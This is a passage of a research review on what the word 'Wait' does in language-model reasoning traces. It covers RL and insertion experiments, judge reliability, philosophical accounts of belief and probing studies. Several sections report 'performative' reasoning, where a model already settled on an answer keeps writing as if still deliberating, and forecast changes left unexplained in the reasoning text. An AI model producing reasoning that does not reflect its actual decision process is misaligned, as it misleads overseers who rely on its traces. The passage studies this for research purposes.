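Open models get the word "Wait" mostly from training data, not from reinforcement learning. Kou and colleagues found that 13 of 14 models acquired it when developers trained them on reasoning traces, and that their base models lacked it. The exception, a model from NVIDIA, opened its sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead, which suggests that models copy whichever words their traces contain.

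To test whether the word contributes to accuracy, the researchers taught Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to use it by training the model on 512 correct traces in which sentences began with "Wait,". The model then used the word 7.5 times per thousand tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, it never used the word in three million tokens of output, yet its accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%.

This training had also favoured short outputs, because nearly half of the model's responses hit the token limit and earned no reward. But when Kou and colleagues repeated the experiment with a higher limit, "Wait" still almost disappeared, while accuracy rose from 43.9% to 68.2%. A version trained on the same traces with "Next," in place of "Wait," improved about as much, from 40.2% to 66.6%.

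The gains from reinforcement learning evidently didn't depend on the word "Wait". However, the planted traces were short and correct, and they used "Wait" only to open sentences. The model may have learned a habit of writing the word without doing any useful checking, and such a habit would be easy to lose.

OLMo-3 already used "wait" before reinforcement learning, but the training made the word more frequent and in some ways less meaningful. The average length of sentences beginning with "wait" fell from 11.8 words to 6.1. On one problem, the original model wrote "wait" 10 times and the trained model 36 times, in traces of roughly similar length. The original model's output included questions such as "Wait, is that correct?" The trained model also used the word to restate values that were already right, as in "Wait, 2 is 2/1."

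### After wrong steps and after correct ones

If "wait" were only a matter of style, it should appear about as often after correct steps as after wrong ones. To test this, Kou and colleagues had the model continue two versions of the same partial solution, one correct and one with a planted arithmetic error. They recorded whether "wait" appeared within the next two sentences.

They summarised the results with two measures from signal detection theory. Let *H* be the share of wrong versions followed by the word and *F* the share of correct ones. The function *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations. Then

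*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

The sensitivity *d*′ is zero if the word is equally common in both cases, and grows as the word becomes more specific to errors. The criterion *c* falls as the model uses the word more readily in general.

| OLMo-3 7B | "Wait" after an error, *H* (%) | "Wait" after correct steps, *F* (%) | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47.1 | 19.9 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
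| After reinforcement learning | 73.7 | 25.4 | 1.29 | 0.01 |

"Wait" was more than twice as common after an error as after correct steps, and reinforcement learning strengthened the link. Kou and colleagues had predicted that the word would lose its connection with errors as it became more frequent. So the model doesn't use the word only as filler, despite cases like "Wait, 2 is 2/1." However, the test covers only planted arithmetic errors, and the change was specific to this kind of training. In OLMo-3 models that had first learned from reasoning traces, reinforcement learning left both measures (calculated for a wider group of correction words) almost unchanged.

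These results show when a model writes "Wait" on its own, but not how the word affects the text that follows, since a model that has detected an error might correct it with or without writing the word.

### Inserting "Wait," after a correct step

To test the word's effect, Kou and colleagues chose 300 points in OLMo-3's traces where the last step was correct and the model had gone on without revising it. At each point they inserted "Wait,", another short opener or nothing, and let the model continue four times.

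They had decided in advance to measure whether the continuation restated the quantity from the last step with a different value. A program could check this for only 128 of the 300 points, because the others lacked a usable equation. After reinforcement learning, "Wait," led to no more changed values than the neutral "Next,". The difference was −1.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.5 to 2.0. (A summary table in the same paper gives −2.3, with an interval from −5.7 to 0.8, which also includes zero.)

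Language-model judges gave different results. The main judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, received the continuations with the inserted word removed and classified whether each one revised the correct step.

| Inserted text | Judged revisions before reinforcement learning (%) | After reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| "Next," | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| "Okay," | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| "Hmm," | 8.8 | 13.2 |
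| "Wait," | 11.7 | 20.8 |
| "Hold on," | 13.3 | 21.3 |

Taken at face value, these figures support the doubt hypothesis. The three words that express hesitation produced more judged revisions than the neutral ones, and "Hold on," did as well as "Wait,". The effect was even larger in the base model Qwen2.5-32B, which almost never writes "wait" on its own. Its rate of judged revisions was 36.2 points higher after "Wait," than after "Next,", although the program found changed values in 3.8% of cases after each. The model may have learned from ordinary text what tends to follow "Wait".

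Neither measurement is reliable enough to settle the matter, and Kou and colleagues call the test inconclusive. Another language model examined 50 cases in which the program had reported a changed value and confirmed only 5. The program also missed all 19 of the judged revisions in which that model found a changed value. The program would probably have missed a real effect, so its result of no difference is uninformative.

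The main judge was unreliable too. On 40 continuations labelled by a panel of people, its agreement with the panel had a κ of 0.3, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. It detected only 27% of the revisions the panel identified, so the true rates could be much higher than those in the table. With a second judge, gpt-oss-20b, the difference between "Wait," and "Next," after reinforcement learning was about 6 points, compared with 15 with the main judge.

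The main judge even got the direction of a trend wrong. On a separate sample of 60 sentences, its labels showed revisions falling from 26.0% to 12.9% during reinforcement learning, while the human labels showed a rise from 1.3% to 15.9%.

### How text can sound like a revision without changing a value

The two measurements could well conflict even if both were accurate. Kou and colleagues count a sentence as a revision if it changes a value, contradicts an earlier statement or restarts a derivation, but the program would detect only the first of these. After "Wait," a model might write "that doesn't look right, let me compute 12 × 15 again" and get 180 a second time. A reader would reasonably call this reconsideration, although the number is the same.

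The model might also switch to another method, rewrite a fraction as a decimal, or reject a correct value and restore it a few sentences later. How such cases count depends on how much of the continuation the measurement covers, and the judge saw only the first three sentences.

This pattern is common when models reason without interference. Kang and colleagues found that successive intermediate answers in a trace agree more than 90% of the time. In the insertion test, the values were already correct, so a careful re-check should have confirmed them. An unchanged value can therefore follow either an empty phrase or a real check, and we can't tell which from the numbers alone.

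### What remains open after wrong steps

For the same reason, finding no difference after correct steps doesn't show what happens after wrong ones. Suppose that after "Next," a model changes the last value 4% of the time, whether it was right or wrong. After "Wait," it redoes the calculation and gets it right 96% of the time. A correct value then changes 4% of the time after either word, so the experiment finds no effect. A wrong value changes 4% of the time after "Next," but after "Wait," it changes at least 96% of the time.

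Inserting "Wait," after correct steps measures something close to the damage rate, *d*, in the earlier formula. The result doesn't depend on the repair rate, *r*, so even a perfectly measured null result would show only that the word does little harm at the points tested.

Tsui's planted mistakes provide better evidence on wrong steps. "Wait" restored more right answers than "But" or "However" did, but the comparison had no neutral word and didn't hold the length of the continuation constant. To separate the effect of the word from that of the extra computation, an experimenter would have to insert both "Wait," and "Next," after both wrong and correct steps, let the model write the same number of tokens each time, and compare the final answers.

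## In what sense could an answer in a reasoning trace be a belief?

Suppose a model writes "the answer is 2" in its reasoning trace, a program inserts "Wait", and the trace ends with 3. Whether the model believed the answer was 2 depends on what a belief is and on what would count as the belief here, whether the written sentence, the model's internal state at that moment, or its general tendency to give that answer. None of the main philosophical accounts treats the written sentence as enough. To argue that the model believed it, we would also need evidence of how the model uses the 2 in later steps and how it would answer other questions.

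### Three accounts of belief

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers use "belief" to mean roughly the attitude we have whenever we take something to be the case, which doesn't require actively reflecting on it. They disagree about what taking something to be the case consists in.

On one view, to believe something is to have a mental representation that plays a particular role. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2018) defend a version of this view in *Against Dispositionalism*. They hold that a belief is a relation to a structured mental representation, and that the regularities in how minds acquire, store and change beliefs determine what this relation is. On this view, to show that a model believes "raspberry" has two r's, we would have to find something inside the model that represents this, and then show that it affects the model's next steps as a belief would.

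It is hard to say where a belief would be stored, because only the text passes from one step of generation to the next. The trace is therefore the nearest thing to a lasting store. But the sentence "the answer is 2" is still in the trace after the model has moved on to 3. If the stored sentence were the belief, the model would end up believing both answers. By then, the model uses the sentence differently.

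Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, treats a belief as a set of dispositions rather than a stored item. To believe that there is beer in the fridge is to be disposed to say so when asked, to look there when you want a beer, to infer that there is something in the fridge, and to be surprised to find no beer. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient, and a person who has only some of them may be in between believing and not believing. A person can also have a disposition without showing it. If Joe keeps quiet about his beer because he is stingy with it, he still believes that it is there.

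For the belief that "raspberry" has two r's, the dispositions would include answering 2 when asked again, agreeing that the number is even, and correcting someone who says three. The trace shows only that the model wrote the sentence once. The model later changed its answer to 3, but that doesn't show it lacked the other dispositions, since people also give up beliefs when they count again.

Schwitzgebel's account includes dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as the feeling of surprise. For machines that may have none, Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, proposes the term "belief*", which leaves consciousness out. A language model has a belief* that P if it meets roughly these conditions:

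- It consistently affirms P when asked directly.
- It often affirms P when P is relevant to something else it is writing.
- It rarely denies P, claims not to know it, or denies what obviously follows from it.
- It commonly draws straightforward conclusions from P and its other beliefs* when they matter to what it is writing.
- These dispositions are fairly stable unless new evidence against P appears.

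In March 2025, Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, and gave the atomic number as 27. Within a few lines, and without an inserted cue, it listed iron as number 26 and concluded that the answer was cobalt. Schwitzgebel concludes that models of that time probably had no belief* on such matters, though they came close enough to having one on common knowledge, such as that Paris is the capital of France.

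On the third account, from Dennett's *True Believers* (1981), a system believes something if that belief is part of the interpretation that best predicts its behaviour. Dennett says we can predict what a system will do from its physics, from its design, or by treating it as a rational agent. To do the last, which he calls the intentional stance, we work out what the system ought to believe and want, and then what it would do as a result.

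Dennett argues that this doesn't make everything a believer. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, but we already knew it would stay put, so the interpretation adds no predictive power. The raspberry case is similar if we predict only that a model about to stop after writing 2 will give 2 as its final answer. Ascribing a belief becomes useful when it also predicts answers to questions nobody has asked yet, such as whether the number of r's is odd.

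Dennett also thinks that a false belief needs a history of mostly true beliefs that explains how the believer came to it. If the model had listed the letters correctly and counted the double r as one, that would explain the 2. If the 2 had no such history, it would be harder to justify calling it a belief. When no interpretation fits well, as can happen when people deceive themselves, Dennett holds that there is no fact of the matter about exactly what the person believes.

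Supporters of the three accounts disagree about what a theory of belief is for. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue that representations explain psychological findings that dispositions do not. Schwitzgebel replies that we ascribe beliefs because we care what others will do, feel and infer, and that a theory based on human mental architecture would rule out aliens and machines too quickly. He also thinks his account handles in-between cases better, but Moore and Botterill (2023) dispute this in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*. For an intermediate answer, the choice of account matters most when the evidence is mixed, for example if the model has a clear internal representation of "2" but gives inconsistent answers to related questions.

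### Do language models have beliefs at all?

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warns that words like "believes" and "knows" encourage people to see language models as more human than they are. Shanahan also argues that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this confuses the goal of training with how a model achieves it. Natural selection favoured reproductive success, yet humans came to track the truth in some areas as a by-product. A model might likewise represent what is true because doing so helps it predict text.

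Dennett's essay suggests another reply. Martians who could predict every human movement from physics alone would not need to ascribe beliefs to us. But they would miss a real pattern, because a stockbroker could place the same order through many different movements, with the same effect on the market. Similarly, an engineer who could calculate every token probability might still miss a pattern in a model's answers.

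Several recent philosophical works are fairly permissive about which AI systems can have beliefs. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) surveys theories of belief and desire and finds that almost all of them allow language agents, systems built around a language model, to have both. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* addresses the question by examining models' internal representations and dispositions to act. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) treats the everyday habit of ascribing beliefs to language models as some evidence that they have them, though other evidence could defeat it, and recommends more caution about consciousness.

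Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned Dennett's idea into an experiment. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, the deception game Werewolf, and forecasting social-science experiments. For each case, they asked for 16 separate responses, including probability estimates, decisions and bets. They then tested whether a single number *z* between 0 and 1, representing the model's degree of belief, could account for all 16. For a yes-or-no decision *j*, their formula is

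logit Pr(*a*ⱼ = 1 | *z*) = *α*ⱼ + *β*ⱼ logit(*z*),

where logit(*x*) = log(*x*/(1 − *x*)) and *β*ⱼ is positive. A stronger belief thus always makes the corresponding action more likely.

For the most capable models, a value of *z* inferred from some responses predicted the others well. Given two cases with different outcomes, the predictions ranked them correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Weaker models did much worse and were more likely to respond differently to equivalent questions. For example, acting only if the probability exceeds one in three is equivalent to accepting a bet that gains two points or loses one. Weaker models often required a higher probability when the choice was presented as a bet.

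The idea of belief may therefore fit the strongest models better than the small open models used in most "Wait" experiments. The results also concern judgements about uncertain events, so they don't show that a number written halfway through a calculation is a belief.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) takes a similar approach to Dennett's but is more cautious. It describes models' beliefs as unstable and far more dependent on context than those of people or animals. Models also readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. This is compatible with Smolin and Wilder's findings, because a model can be consistent within one context and still change when the context does.

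### Guesses, hypotheses and acceptance

Even if a model has beliefs, an answer in its trace may not express one. Shah and Velleman (2005) point out in *Doxastic Deliberation* that believing, assuming and imagining something all involve regarding it as true, so we need to ask what distinguishes belief from the other two.

The 2 might be a guess, if the model would have written 3 almost as readily. Or it might be a working hypothesis, which people can adopt and test without taking a stand on whether it is true. The confident wording doesn't rule out a working hypothesis. Reasoning traces in training data often state an answer and then check it, so the model may have learned to write "the answer is 2" as a step before checking.

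The model also has to answer the question with a number. Dennett imagines a diner who asks for some baked beans and hears "Yes sir. How many?" To put their wishes and convictions into words, people often have to state them more precisely than they hold them, which can make beliefs seem like sentences stored in the head. A model whose internal state only slightly favours 2 over 3 still has to write one or the other, so its answer has the form of an assertion but overstates whatever conviction the model has.

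Acceptance is the attitude most easily confused with belief. L. Jonathan Cohen defined acceptance as a policy of including a proposition "among one's premises for deciding what to do or think", whether or not it feels true, and belief as a disposition to feel that it is true. Alston builds on this distinction in *Belief, Acceptance, and Religious Faith* with the example of a defensive captain in American football. The captain thinks the other team will probably run through the middle, but isn't sure. Since the players have to stand somewhere, the captain accepts that the other team will do this and positions them accordingly.

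Alston finds two main differences between belief and acceptance. Belief involves a sense that a proposition is true, and we can't choose it, whereas acceptance is voluntary. These differences don't help much in telling whether a language model believes an answer or only accepts it, because we can't establish what the model feels, if anything, and it is unclear what would count as a choice. In other respects belief and acceptance look alike, since both lead a person to affirm the proposition, reason from it and act on it.

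Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, describes a difference between acceptance and belief that is easier to test. Practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept something in one context and not in another, even where it is relevant to both. A model that must give some answer before it reaches its token limit is under similar pressure. If it uses the answer 2 for the rest of one calculation but answers 3 whenever the same question comes up elsewhere, its attitude to the 2 looks more like acceptance than belief.

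### The sentence, the state and the disposition

The written sentence is the easiest of the three possible bearers to observe, but the weakest candidate. It stays in the trace even after the model has rejected it, and it would be the same if an experimenter had planted it, as Tsui did with the wrong answers in Self-Correction Bench. At most, it expresses a belief or is evidence of one.

The internal state is the network's activations as the model writes the 2. These might represent 2 as the right answer, as a doubtful one, or only as the next thing to write. Researchers use probes to try to distinguish such possibilities.

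A model's standing disposition is the answer it tends to give over many samples. Suppose a model is asked the raspberry question 100 times and answers 3 in 80 runs and 2 in the other 20. A trace that contains a 2 departs from the model's usual answer, and if inserting "Wait" leads to a 3, the trace has returned to that answer. Inserting the word doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, so if we asked the question another 100 times without it, we should expect about the same split. If the model's belief is its standing disposition, then inserting "Wait" can't change that belief.

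An experimenter can also sample from partway through a trace by letting the model continue many times from the same text. This measures the disposition of one instance, meaning the model together with the text in its context. An instance whose trace contains a miscount may be strongly disposed to say 2 even though the model usually says 3.

Smolin and Wilder measured how much instances of a model differ. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about each case five times without stating a probability, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. Responses from one instance helped predict those of another, but responses from the same instance were generally better predictors.

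The instance is the most plausible candidate for holding a belief that changes during a trace, because its disposition can change as the text grows, even though the weights stay the same. Whether its answer is a belief depends on how the instance behaves when we ask it other questions too.

### Four tests

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether an internal representation is belief-like, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

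- Accuracy: on subjects where the model should know the facts, what the representation marks as true is mostly true.
- Coherence: it gives consistent results across rewordings and logical combinations of statements.
- Uniformity: the same way of reading it works across different subjects.
- Use: the model relies on it in working out what to write.

A representation can meet one standard and fail another. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, examined a method that had identified true statements with more than 80% accuracy on a set of common facts. Its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when they added negations such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested language models against all four standards. They found strong accuracy and use in large models but only moderate coherence,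 and uniformity depended on training the probes on varied data.

These standards need some adaptation for a single answer. The 2 is false, but a false belief is still a belief, so we can't require accuracy, though we can require the answer to respond to evidence. Uniformity concerns whether a measuring method works across subjects, so it doesn't apply to one answer. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether beliefs must be stable over time, but Schwitzgebel's last condition for belief* requires it. Given Shanahan's scepticism, we also can't count confident wording as evidence of belief, since models learn to imitate what people write. This leaves four tests, all of which depend on what the model does with an answer.

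*Sensitivity to evidence.* Relevant evidence should change the answer in the right direction. After the answer 2, an experimenter could insert the correct spelling with its letters numbered in some runs, and an irrelevant passage of the same length in others. The answer is sensitive to this evidence if it changes from 2 to 3 in a clearly greater share of runs after the spelling than after the irrelevant passage.

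Without new evidence, the answer should stay the same after a change of wording, a neutral continuation or a repeated question. In the same experiment, *n* should therefore be low, as should the share of changes to any other number. If *e* is 90% and *n* is 5%, the answer passes both tests. If both are 90%, the model usually abandons the answer with or without new evidence. If both are zero, the answer is stable but doesn't respond to evidence.

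A recount can produce new evidence, since the model may notice a letter it missed. The model therefore doesn't fail the stability test by changing its answer after a recount, though it does if it changes its answer without any new consideration. The test matters for reasoning traces in general. Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues argue in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models on the Logical Conversation Process* that we can reliably read a growing text as a model's reasoning only if the model's underlying belief changes consistently with the text.

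If a model believes an answer, it should use that answer in later steps. For example, if the question asks for five times the number of r's and the model believes there are two, it should write 10. The experimenter can change the 2 in the trace to a 4 and see whether the result becomes 20. If it stays at 10, the written number probably played no part in the calculation. If it becomes 20, that is only weak evidence of belief, because a model may calculate with whatever number is in the text, and people also reason from hypotheses and from things they accept without believing.

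*Coherence with other answers.* A model that believes "raspberry" has two r's should not also answer that "rasp" has one and "berry" has two. An experimenter can test this by asking such questions in separate continuations of the same trace, so that one answer doesn't influence another. The standard can't be perfect consistency, because people have beliefs without being perfectly consistent.

### Which accounts require which tests?

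The three accounts give these tests different weight.

| Account | Sensitivity to evidence | Stability | Use | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored representation | Required in some form | Long enough to play its role | Required | Not strictly required |
| Pattern of dispositions | Counts towards belief | Counts towards belief | Counts towards belief | Counts towards belief |
| Best interpretation | Required | As far as prediction needs it | Required | Required to a fair degree |

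On the representational account, a representation counts as a belief only through the role it plays, so the model must use it. Beliefs must also change in regular ways, though not necessarily as evidence rationally requires. Coherence is not strictly necessary, since a mind could store two representations that contradict each other. Herrmann and Levinstein ask for more coherence because they want to identify representations that help explain a model's success and that researchers can measure reliably.

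On Schwitzgebel's original account, all four tests matter, but an answer can be a belief without passing every one. The conditions for belief* are more specific, but they also cover all four tests and allow for some failure. On Dennett's account, we first assume that the system is rational and then make allowances for its lapses, so sensitivity, use and coherence are part of the interpretation from the start. A belief can be brief, as long as ascribing it helps us predict what the system does while it lasts.

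The accounts can therefore disagree about the same result. Suppose researchers find an internal state representing two r's in "raspberry". Later calculations depend on this state, and it changes in response to evidence, but the model also writes that "rasp" has one r and "berry" has two. On the representational account, the model could still believe that the answer is 2. For Schwitzgebel, this would probably be an in-between case, and for Dennett, there might be no fact about whether the model believes it.

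## Does the model's internal state change when its answer does?

The model's internal state sometimes changes when its answer does, but the two don't reliably change together. Researchers can often predict a model's answer from its activations before the model writes it. In traces where the confidence of this prediction stays high throughout, the model changes course about half as often per step as in other traces. Nearly all of the evidence concerns spontaneous revisions, and no published study seems to have tracked a reasoning model's internal answer before and after an inserted "Wait".

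### How to read an answer early

The simplest method, the "logit lens", turns activations into words. A language model converts the activations of its last layer into a probability for every token, and the logit lens applies the same conversion to an earlier layer. *MicroLens* (2026) gives the example of asking a small model for the capital of the country that contains the Sydney Opera House. At the question mark, the lens ranks "Canberra" first from layer 27 of 34, before the model has written that the country is Australia.

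Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, recorded the activations of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as they answered multiple-choice questions. They then trained probes to predict the model's final choice from the beginning of a trace. A probe that read one token at a time predicted R1's choice in 31.9% of cases, barely better than chance. A probe that combined all the tokens so far, and learned how much weight to give each, reached 88.0%. The answer is evidently readable at some tokens and not at others.

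Forced early answering needs no training. A program cuts the trace at a chosen point, adds the end-of-thinking marker and the opening of an answer, and reads the probabilities the model assigns to the letters A to D. This method uses the forced stop from budget forcing for measurement.

The two methods measure different things. Forced answering shows what this instance of the model would answer if it had to stop now. On Schwitzgebel's account, that disposition is one of those that make up a belief, but a model that must pick a letter will pick one even when it is guessing. The interruption can also distort the result. In the smaller distilled versions of R1, forced answers predicted the final answer less well than probes did, and for two of these models they became less accurate in the second half of the trace. Boppana and colleagues suggest that the model may have built a plausible answer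 from whatever calculation was under way.

Boppana and colleagues, however, trained their probes to predict the final answer. Suppose a model would answer B if stopped now, but has just written a line that will lead it to C. An ideal probe would already predict C. High confidence from the probe may therefore mean only that the final answer is predictable. Boppana and colleagues found that a probe trained on random labels did no better than chance, and concluded that their probes don't work out the answers themselves. This check shows little, because even a very powerful probe couldn't learn the right answers from random labels.

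The model may also not be using an answer that a probe can read from its activations. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) found information about the correct option in the activations well before the model answered. But replacing the part of the activations that the probe read strongly affected the answer only just before the model wrote its letter. A probe alone therefore can't show whether the model is using the information, which is one of the four tests of belief.

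Probes can still detect changes that don't appear in the reasoning text. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) altered the input to a forecasting model in 1,792 cases, by removing an article or adding a distraction. The size of the change in the forecast had a correlation of 0.565 with the size of the change in the probe's reading, but only 0.215 with changes in the reasoning text. In 119 cases, the forecast changed without any explanation in the reasoning text.

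The place in the text where we look for a change also matters, because the activations at a token depend only on that token and the text before it. Appending "Wait" leaves the activations at "the answer is 2" unchanged, so only the activations at later tokens can reflect a different answer. A probe that combines activations from all the tokens so far mixes the old state with the new one, so it may lag behind a real change.

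### Easy questions and hard ones

Boppana and colleagues compared probes and forced answers with what another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could tell from the text. Gemini was given the trace so far and named the answer the trace was leading to, or replied "N/A" if that was unclear. The questions came from MMLU-Redux, which covers 57 subjects and mostly requires recall, and GPQA Diamond, where questions usually take several steps.

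On MMLU-Redux, probes and forced answers predicted the final answer well from the start of the trace, long before the reader could. On GPQA Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. The researchers quantified this by comparing how steeply the probe's and the reader's accuracy rose over the trace. A difference of zero means they rose at the same rate. For R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond.

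The researchers call reasoning performative when the model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were still working it out. In one example, R1 had to choose the meaning of the term "New World Order" from four options. The probe's reading for one option was above 90% from the first step. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and it went through all four options three times without any change in the reading.

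The gap arises partly because the reader was instructed to wait for clear signs of commitment and to prefer "N/A" to an early guess, while the probe was trained to anticipate the final answer. Forced answering involves no such training, yet it gave similar differences for R1, 0.505 on the easy questions and 0.010 on the hard ones, which makes the contrast more convincing. The result for gpt-oss-120b is less clear, because its difference was 0.435 on the easy questions but still 0.227 on the hard ones, where its probe predicted only 51% of final answers.

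If an answer is settled before the trace begins, an inserted "Wait" is unlikely to change it. Stopping R1 as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence kept 97% of its accuracy on MMLU-Redux and used 68% fewer tokens. Smaller models seem to settle on an answer later. For the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled version, the probe started near chance on the same questions and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. Most experiments with "Wait" use small models, whose answers are therefore more likely to be settled during the trace.

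### Changes of course and changes in the reading

The same language model also labelled three kinds of event in the traces: backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations. Boppana and colleagues called a trace highly confident if the probe gave the final answer a probability of at least 90% throughout. On MMLU-Redux, 215 of R1's 522 traces and 124 of gpt-oss-120b's 514 were highly confident. The table shows the number of events per 100 steps, where a step is a paragraph.

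| Event | R1, highly confident | R1, other | gpt-oss-120b, highly confident | gpt-oss-120b, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration | 1.5 | 3.3 | 4.3 | 6.8 |
| Realisation | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Backtracking | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| All | 2.0 | 4.5 | 5.3 | 9.6 |

The counts support a weaker claim than the one in the paper's summary, which is that such events occur almost exclusively in responses with large shifts in the probe's reading. If R1's traces were equally long in both groups, about a quarter of its changes of course would be in highly confident traces. The other group also includes traces whose reading stayed steady at a lower level, so the comparison doesn't isolate shifts. Difficulty could produce the same pattern, since a hard question may both lower the probe's confidence and prompt more re-checking. The labels add some uncertainty, because Kou and colleagues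 found that automated judges can get trends in revision backwards.

If reconsiderations express changes in the model's internal state, the two should occur close together. Boppana and colleagues looked for steps where the probability of the leading answer shifted by at least 20 percentage points, and for reconsiderations within ten steps of those shifts. For R1 on MMLU-Redux, reconsiderations were twice as common after a shift as in stretches without one, but this pattern disappeared on GPQA Diamond. Reconsiderations in R1 did little to predict later shifts. For gpt-oss-120b, reconsiderations seemed to come before shifts on both sets of questions, but the trends depended heavily on the chosen threshold and window. The researchers concluded that there is no consistent relationship between reconsiderations and nearby shifts.

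For an inserted "Wait", the effect of the text on the model's internal state matters most, because the program supplies the text first, but the evidence for this effect is also the weakest. Individual traces can still show the text and the state changing together. On a question about printing in Python 3, the reading of R1's internal state first favoured the answer that would be right in Python 2 and rose to 90%. At step 38, R1 identified the difference between the versions, and the text and the reading changed at about the same time.

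### "Wait" before and after the jump

Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Oops, Wait*, used forced answering to track the probability of the right answer through mathematics and science traces. For answers with several digits, they multiplied together the probabilities of each digit given the ones before it. The probability of the right answer often rose suddenly instead of gradually. They defined the jump as the point with the largest difference between the average of the next four measurements and the average of the previous four.

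They call a "wait" before the jump a "rethink" and one after it a "recall". A rethink typically tries another line of reasoning, while a recall re-checks an answer the model has already reached. This distinction helps explain why the word can come before a correction in one place and change nothing in another. However, the labels can only be assigned in hindsight. Every trace has a largest jump, so some "waits" would fall before it even if the word had no effect.

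The researchers compared s1.1-32B, trained on 1,000 examples, with R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, trained on about 800,000. s1.1-32B used about 1.5 times as many rethinks, but a rethink in R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was about four times as likely to be followed, within 384 tokens, by a rise of more than 80 percentage points in the probability of the right answer. Training on a few traces may therefore teach a model to write "Wait" without teaching it when a new approach is worth trying.

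The results of suppressing "Wait", "Alternatively" and other words associated with wrong answers are consistent with this. Suppression lowered the distilled model's average accuracy from 81.0% to 77.3% and raised s1.1-32B's slightly, from 70.2% to 71.2%. But the words were suppressed as a group, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of "Wait", and Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that the rest of their analysis is correlational.

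They also conjecture, but didn't test, that budget forcing works because the jump occurs once the number of "waits" in a trace reaches some internal threshold. If a model already has the right answer when it tries to stop, the jump has usually happened, so the inserted "Wait" comes after it. The "Wait" can come before a jump towards the right answer mainly when the model was about to stop with a wrong one.

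### Does seeing its own answer make a model keep it?

An inserted "Wait" normally leaves the earlier answer in view. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested what difference this makes. They asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city and read its confidence from the probabilities of the two options. They then gave it advice, supposedly from another language model, and asked for a final answer. They either showed the model its first answer or replaced that answer with "xx". The advice agreed with the first answer, opposed it or was also replaced with "xx".

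The model changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when the first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. It changed its answer more often when its initial confidence was lower. GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept visible answers more often than hidden ones.

These averages cover all three kinds of advice, and the condition with no advice is the closest to a bare "Wait". In that condition, the model never changed a visible answer across six versions of 2,000 questions. It changed a hidden answer about 12% of the time, judging by the averages for the other conditions. The model changed visible answers only after opposing advice, which overturned 39.2% of visible answers and 85.0% of hidden ones.

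Simple copying doesn't explain this. When the researchers asked which of two numbers was even and replaced the model's answer with the wrong one, the model changed that answer 74.5% of the time, so it was still taking the question into account. It also mattered whose answer the model thought it was reviewing. When the prompt attributed the first answer to another model, the rates with the answer visible and hidden were almost the same, at 33.2% and 31.3%. Tsui's work on mistakes in the model's own turn supports this, including the direction it found in the activations that distinguishes those mistakes from a user's.

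If "Wait" works like the condition with no advice, models should almost always keep their answers. In Wu's tests, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B did, but Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct often changed its answer. One likely reason the prediction failed for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct is that Kumaran and colleagues asked for an immediate answer in a fixed format, whereas a model can write a new calculation after an inserted "Wait". That calculation may give the model something to compare with its old answer.

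A model might also respond to "Wait" as it does to opposing advice. To see how strong that response is, let *p* be the model's initial confidence and *q* the stated accuracy of an adviser who disagrees. An ideal reasoner's confidence in the first answer would become

*p*′ = (1 − *q*)*p* / [(1 − *q*)*p* + *q*(1 − *p*)].

With *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.7, confidence should fall to 0.63. When its first answer was hidden, the model's confidence moved on average 2.58 times as far as this rule requires. It even responded to advice with a stated accuracy of 50%, which gives no useful information on a two-way choice. Given that advice, it switched answers more than half the time unless its initial confidence was above about 0.77.

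Replacing the intermediate answer in the trace with "xx" before inserting "Wait" could test whether seeing that answer affects how the model responds to the word. If the results also hold for "Wait", the model should change its answer more often when the intermediate answer is hidden.

### What happens inside a model before "wait"

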